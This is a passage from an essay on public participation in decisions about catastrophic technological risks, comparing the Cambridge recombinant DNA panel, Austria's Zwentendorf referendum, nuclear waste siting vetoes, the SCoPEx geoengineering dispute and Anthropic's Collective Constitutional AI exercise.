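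Regulation did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city and that nobody has linked a public health crisis to the research. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment. Scheffler attributes this to investors' liking for predictable rules, especially once Cambridge had settled a debate that other towns had yet to begin. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, so the rules may have helped less than their admirers think. Still, the case is a counterexample to the fear that people will stop any new technology they get to judge. The panel could propose conditions, which a yes-or-no vote would not have allowed.

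The panel treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its task, and it represented only Cambridge. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had asked why people were talking only about the city, since "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to calm local fears, but if he was right, the panel's nine residents were advising on a risk to the rest of the world as well as to Cambridge.

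### Austria votes on a finished reactor

In 1978, Austria voted on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, which was ready to operate at Zwentendorf, about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. *The AAI-Page* (1998), published in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, calls this the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy.

Austrians could not demand the vote themselves. Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* explains that a parliamentary majority decides whether an ordinary law goes to a referendum. According to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, resisted a referendum until the opposition People's Party refused to share responsibility for opening the plant. Polls had predicted a clear majority in favour. On 5 November, 1,606,308 people voted against and 1,576,839 in favour, or 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, on a turnout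 of 64 per cent. The plant would have opened if 15,000 of those who voted against had voted in favour.

It's hard to know how many voters were judging the risk of an accident. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the House of Austrian History's *1974–1978* reports that members of the People's Party then campaigned harder against the plant. Bayer thinks the decisive factor was probably that the party did not urge its many pro-nuclear supporters to vote yes, so many stayed at home. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE denies that Kreisky's hint won the vote for its side, citing a 1980 poll of 1,500 people in which 52.5 per cent still opposed the plant. But a poll of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and Bayer reports that opinion moved in favour of the plant in the following years.

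The regional results pose a problem for the view that influence should follow exposure. In Vienna, 55 per cent voted to open the plant, while in Vorarlberg, in the far west of the country, 84 per cent voted against it after a long campaign against a planned Swiss reactor just across the border. Weighting votes by exposure to an accident at Zwentendorf would have given the Viennese more influence and Vorarlbergers less, which could have reversed the close result. Czechoslovaks had no vote, though some lived much nearer to the plant than anyone in Vorarlberg.

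Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December. The governing Social Democrats tried and failed to arrange a second referendum in 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster a year later ended any prospect of opening the plant. According to its website, the Zwentendorf plant, which never ran, cost a total of 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Much of that money was spent before the public could vote. The refusal also led utilities to build a coal-fired power station nearby, and coal smoke too harms people who did not choose to be exposed to it.

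### Local vetoes over nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so several countries plan to bury it deep underground. In Finland, the municipality that would host the repository can veto it. Posiva, the private company responsible for the waste, investigated four sites in detail. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory notes that all four were geologically suitable, so Posiva could consider local acceptance.

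According to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*, support for a repository was highest in Eurajoki and Loviisa, and most of the spent fuel was already on Eurajoki's island of Olkiluoto. Eurajoki's council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. The national government then had to judge whether the project was in the "overall interest of society" (Finnish Government, *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000*, 2001). Parliament ratified the government's decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, with one abstention and 37 members absent (Nuclear Engineering International, 2001).

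Jalonen (2014) attributes Eurajoki's agreement partly to jobs and partly to trust built up over years of living with nuclear plants. Money also mattered, and *Local Negotiation on Compensation* analyses how the municipality bargained with the nuclear companies over what they would pay. The veto presumably strengthened the municipality's position by giving it something to bargain with, which the non-users of the firm's product lack. A joint working party met 21 times, but researchers could not read its minutes until after a court ruling in 2006, which makes it harder to say how well informed the town's agreement was.

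In the 1990s, Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, looked for municipalities willing to host a repository for spent fuel. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected it in local referendums, and SKB went elsewhere. Östhammar, which already had the Forsmark nuclear plant, accepted the repository in October 2020 by 38 council votes to 7. *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, by MKG, an environmental group that scrutinises the waste programme, records that some councillors wondered why the municipality would not wait for the results of a relevant experiment. The national government approved the repository in 2022, and construction started in 2025. Swedish law allows the government to override a municipality's refusal in exceptional cases, but the government did not need to use this power.

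Nevada's veto was much weaker. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain, before the department had finished comparing it with others. The governor could object, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could overrule him. Governor Kenny Guinn objected in April 2002. The House overrode him by 306 votes to 117, and the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the resolution before passing it. Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and in Congress. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to abandon it, and Congress then stopped funding it. The United States still has no permanent repository for commercial spent fuel.

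The comparison offers some support for the view that repositories get built when the hosts' veto is genuine rather than a sham, but the places differed in other ways. The Finnish and Swedish hosts already had reactors and the jobs that came with them. Nevada had no nuclear power stations, and its people remembered decades of atomic bomb tests. Officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain lies, were also far friendlier to the project than the state was, so the repository might have had local consent if the county had held the veto.

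A government can accept a local veto much more easily when it has several possible sites for a repository. If each of four towns independently has a 25 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is about 68 per cent. With only one site, the chance is 25 per cent, and a government that needs the repository has a strong motive to overrule a refusal. The Swiss government raised a constitutional objection in the 1970s, when campaigners wanted new nuclear plants to depend on regional votes. According to Swissvotes, the government argued that regional votes should not bind federal authorities carrying out federal law.

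### Geoengineering and the Saami objection

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project to release a small amount of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and study how it behaved. The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing anything.

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting to the flight. Nobody had consulted the Saami, and the council considered the technology too dangerous to develop. The council had no legal veto, but an independent advisory committee appointed by Harvard recommended postponing the flight until the team had heard from people in Sweden. The Swedish company that was due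 to launch the balloon withdrew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without ever releasing the dust.

The flight itself would hardly have endangered anybody. *Systemic risks and solar climate engineering research* (Hofbauer 2023) explains why people might object anyway. The prospect of a technical way to cool the planet could weaken society's willingness to cut emissions, a danger known as *mitigation deterrence*. Hofbauer treats this as a risk of the research as well as of its eventual use. He also argues that identifying a risk requires a judgement about what matters, so the people with a stake in the outcome need to take part. He thinks a well-governed programme could reduce the danger, so he does not conclude that research must stop.

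If Hofbauer is right, people all over the world had a stake in SCoPEx. The Saami had good reason to complain that nobody had discussed a project on their land with them. But farmers in hotter countries might have wanted the results, and nobody had asked them either.

Private companies have been less willing to wait. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and it has financed later launches by selling "cooling credits". The Mexican government announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023. The company continued in the United States, where in 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its launches. A better-funded company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles and said that outdoor tests could begin in 2026. It has said it would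 deploy the particles only at the request of governments, which leaves open whether it would need anyone's agreement before testing them.

The Saami Council's objection therefore stopped a university team that had set up a committee to advise it on such matters, but it could not restrain companies without one. If a hearing depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the project, it restrains the most considerate people, while others can proceed without a hearing.

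### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, on an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. A "constitution" here is a written set of principles that a company uses to train a model. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), the organisers invited about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles and vote on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the results into a public constitution, trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

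The two documents overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning.

Participants could influence how one experimental model behaved, but not whether Anthropic would build more powerful models or how great a risk of catastrophe it would accept. They also could not require the company to use their principles in a product. Anthropic did adopt a principle on disability rights from the experiment for its Claude 3 models in 2024. But Abiri complains that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 neither mentions the experiment nor incorporates any of its lessons.

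Abiri thinks the experiment proved that democratic input works, but one comparison between two models is too little evidence for that, and a principle can seem to be missing from one list because it is worded differently there. His main argument, that transparency is different from legitimacy, does not depend on the experiment. Anthropic published its reasoning in great detail, but publication does not make the company accountable to the people its models affect. A more thorough document may even do harm if it seems to settle questions that the public should still be debating.

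Abiri also points out that the 2026 constitution does not fully cover some specialised models, and Anthropic has said that models for the American military would not necessarily train on it. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic relied on its contract to refuse uses involving fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting but thinks such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on the courage of one chief executive.

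Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that members of the public draft a constitution for AI through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would require or strongly encourage developers to train every leading model in the country on it. The plan also includes "AI courts" and a system for checking that companies comply.

The proposal would give participants far more power than the 2023 exercise did, because a company could not set the result aside. But it has limits as a response to catastrophic risk. Abiri calls it a thought experiment and assumes that training on a constitution works as its developers claim, which many people who fear a catastrophe doubt. The public would choose the values a company tries to instil, not how large a chance of failure to accept. And each country's constitution would cover only models used there, although a disaster could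 spread anywhere.

More recent deliberations have also left the decision to others. Stanford ran one in October 2025 on a Colorado law that legislators could still amend. The participants' views might have influenced the legislators, who were free to ignore the results. The city of Cambridge also held a town hall meeting about AI in 2025, according to Cambridge Day. Half a century earlier, the city council could inspect and close laboratories within city limits, but it has no comparable power over a model that a company trains in another state.

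### Fixed agendas, weak powers and missing people

The table places each case on Arnstein's ladder according to how much formal power people held. The placements are approximate because Arnstein did not design the ladder for these cases.

| Case | Who set the question | Who took part | Binding result? | Approximate rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus hearings | The applicant and the authority | Anyone concerned who responds | No, but the authority must give reasons | Consultation |
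| Cambridge panel | The city manager | Nine residents he chose | No | Placation |
| Zwentendorf | Parliament | About 3.2 million voters | Yes | Delegated power |
| Eurajoki | Posiva and the government | 27 councillors | Yes, if they refused | Delegated power |
| Yucca Mountain | Congress | Nevada's governor | No, Congress could override him | Placation |
| SCoPEx | The Harvard team | Groups that objected unasked | No | None at first |
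| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and its partner | About 1,000 Americans | No | Consultation |

The people at risk did not choose the question in any of these cases. Austrians voted on a reactor only after it was ready to run, and could not choose a different energy policy. Nevada could object to Yucca Mountain but could not reopen the search for other sites. The Americans who wrote principles for an AI model were not asked whether the world needed a more powerful one. Hansson's complaint about finished proposals applies to all of these cases, even where a vote was binding.

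Formal power was a poor guide to influence. Cambridge's panel could only advise, yet almost all its recommendations became law. Nevada's governor had a formal veto but was overruled. The panel succeeded because an elected council with legal power over the laboratories had asked for its advice while residents were watching closely. Anthropic's participants advised a company that answered to nobody outside it for how it used their principles. Advice can therefore influence decisions, but it needs the backing of a public body that can give orders to the people creating the risk.

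The participants were often unrepresentative of the people exposed. Sullivan chose his panel himself. Hearings attract people with the time and confidence to attend, and studies of participation find that education, gender, ethnicity and age all affect who takes part. A 2008 postal survey in Eurajoki suggested that women and poorer residents were less willing to accept the waste than men and richer residents, a difference that a council vote of 20 to 7 could easily hide. Random selection would reduce this problem, but only within the population sampled, and even a perfect sample of Americans would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity.

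### From one town to the whole world

A handful of famous cases cannot show how well participation usually works. People remember Cambridge and Zwentendorf because the arguments were fierce and the results surprising, while hundreds of dull hearings are mostly forgotten. There is no way to test whether Harvard's laboratory would have been just as safe without the 1976 panel. The cases also differ in country, decade, technology and how much power people held, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one of these.

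These cases provide even less evidence about whether participants judged catastrophic risks correctly. Suppose the Cambridge panel had unknowingly approved research with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. There would still have been a 999 in 1,000 chance that no disaster occurred. To be 95 per cent confident that panels were approving projects with an average risk below that level, researchers would need about 3,000 independent approvals without a disaster. If a panel wrongly refused a safe project, there would usually be no accident statistics to show the mistake.

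The cases do show that lay people can work through disputed technical evidence and reach a qualified answer. They also show that a community with real power to refuse a dangerous facility will sometimes accept it, and that an industry can still grow after consultation, as it did in Cambridge.

Some of these methods would scale better than others. A hearing does not need a fixed electorate, and the Aarhus Convention already lets people comment across borders. But the convention binds only the countries that joined it, and the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has not. A worldwide referendum would need an electoral roll and an authority that every country accepted, and neither exists.

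A local veto is even harder to extend to worldwide risks. Eurajoki could refuse the waste because Finland had other places to put it, and a refusal would have moved the danger away from the town. A town that refused a laboratory posing a worldwide risk would gain little if the laboratory opened elsewhere. Barbara Ackermann, a Cambridge councillor, made a similar point in 1977 when she predicted that scientists who could not do the research in their laboratories would do it in basements in nearby Belmont.

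A panel chosen by lot may be the easiest method to extend to larger populations, because the panel can stay small. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss the climate crisis before the United Nations summit in Glasgow. Each member represented nearly 80 million people. The assembly produced a declaration, but the governments at the summit had no obligation to answer it.

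Such a panel would need an international body that could act on its advice, and governments have been reluctant to create one for geoengineering. In 2024 Switzerland proposed that the United Nations Environment Assembly set up a group of experts merely to study solar geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal after countries could not agree on the terms.
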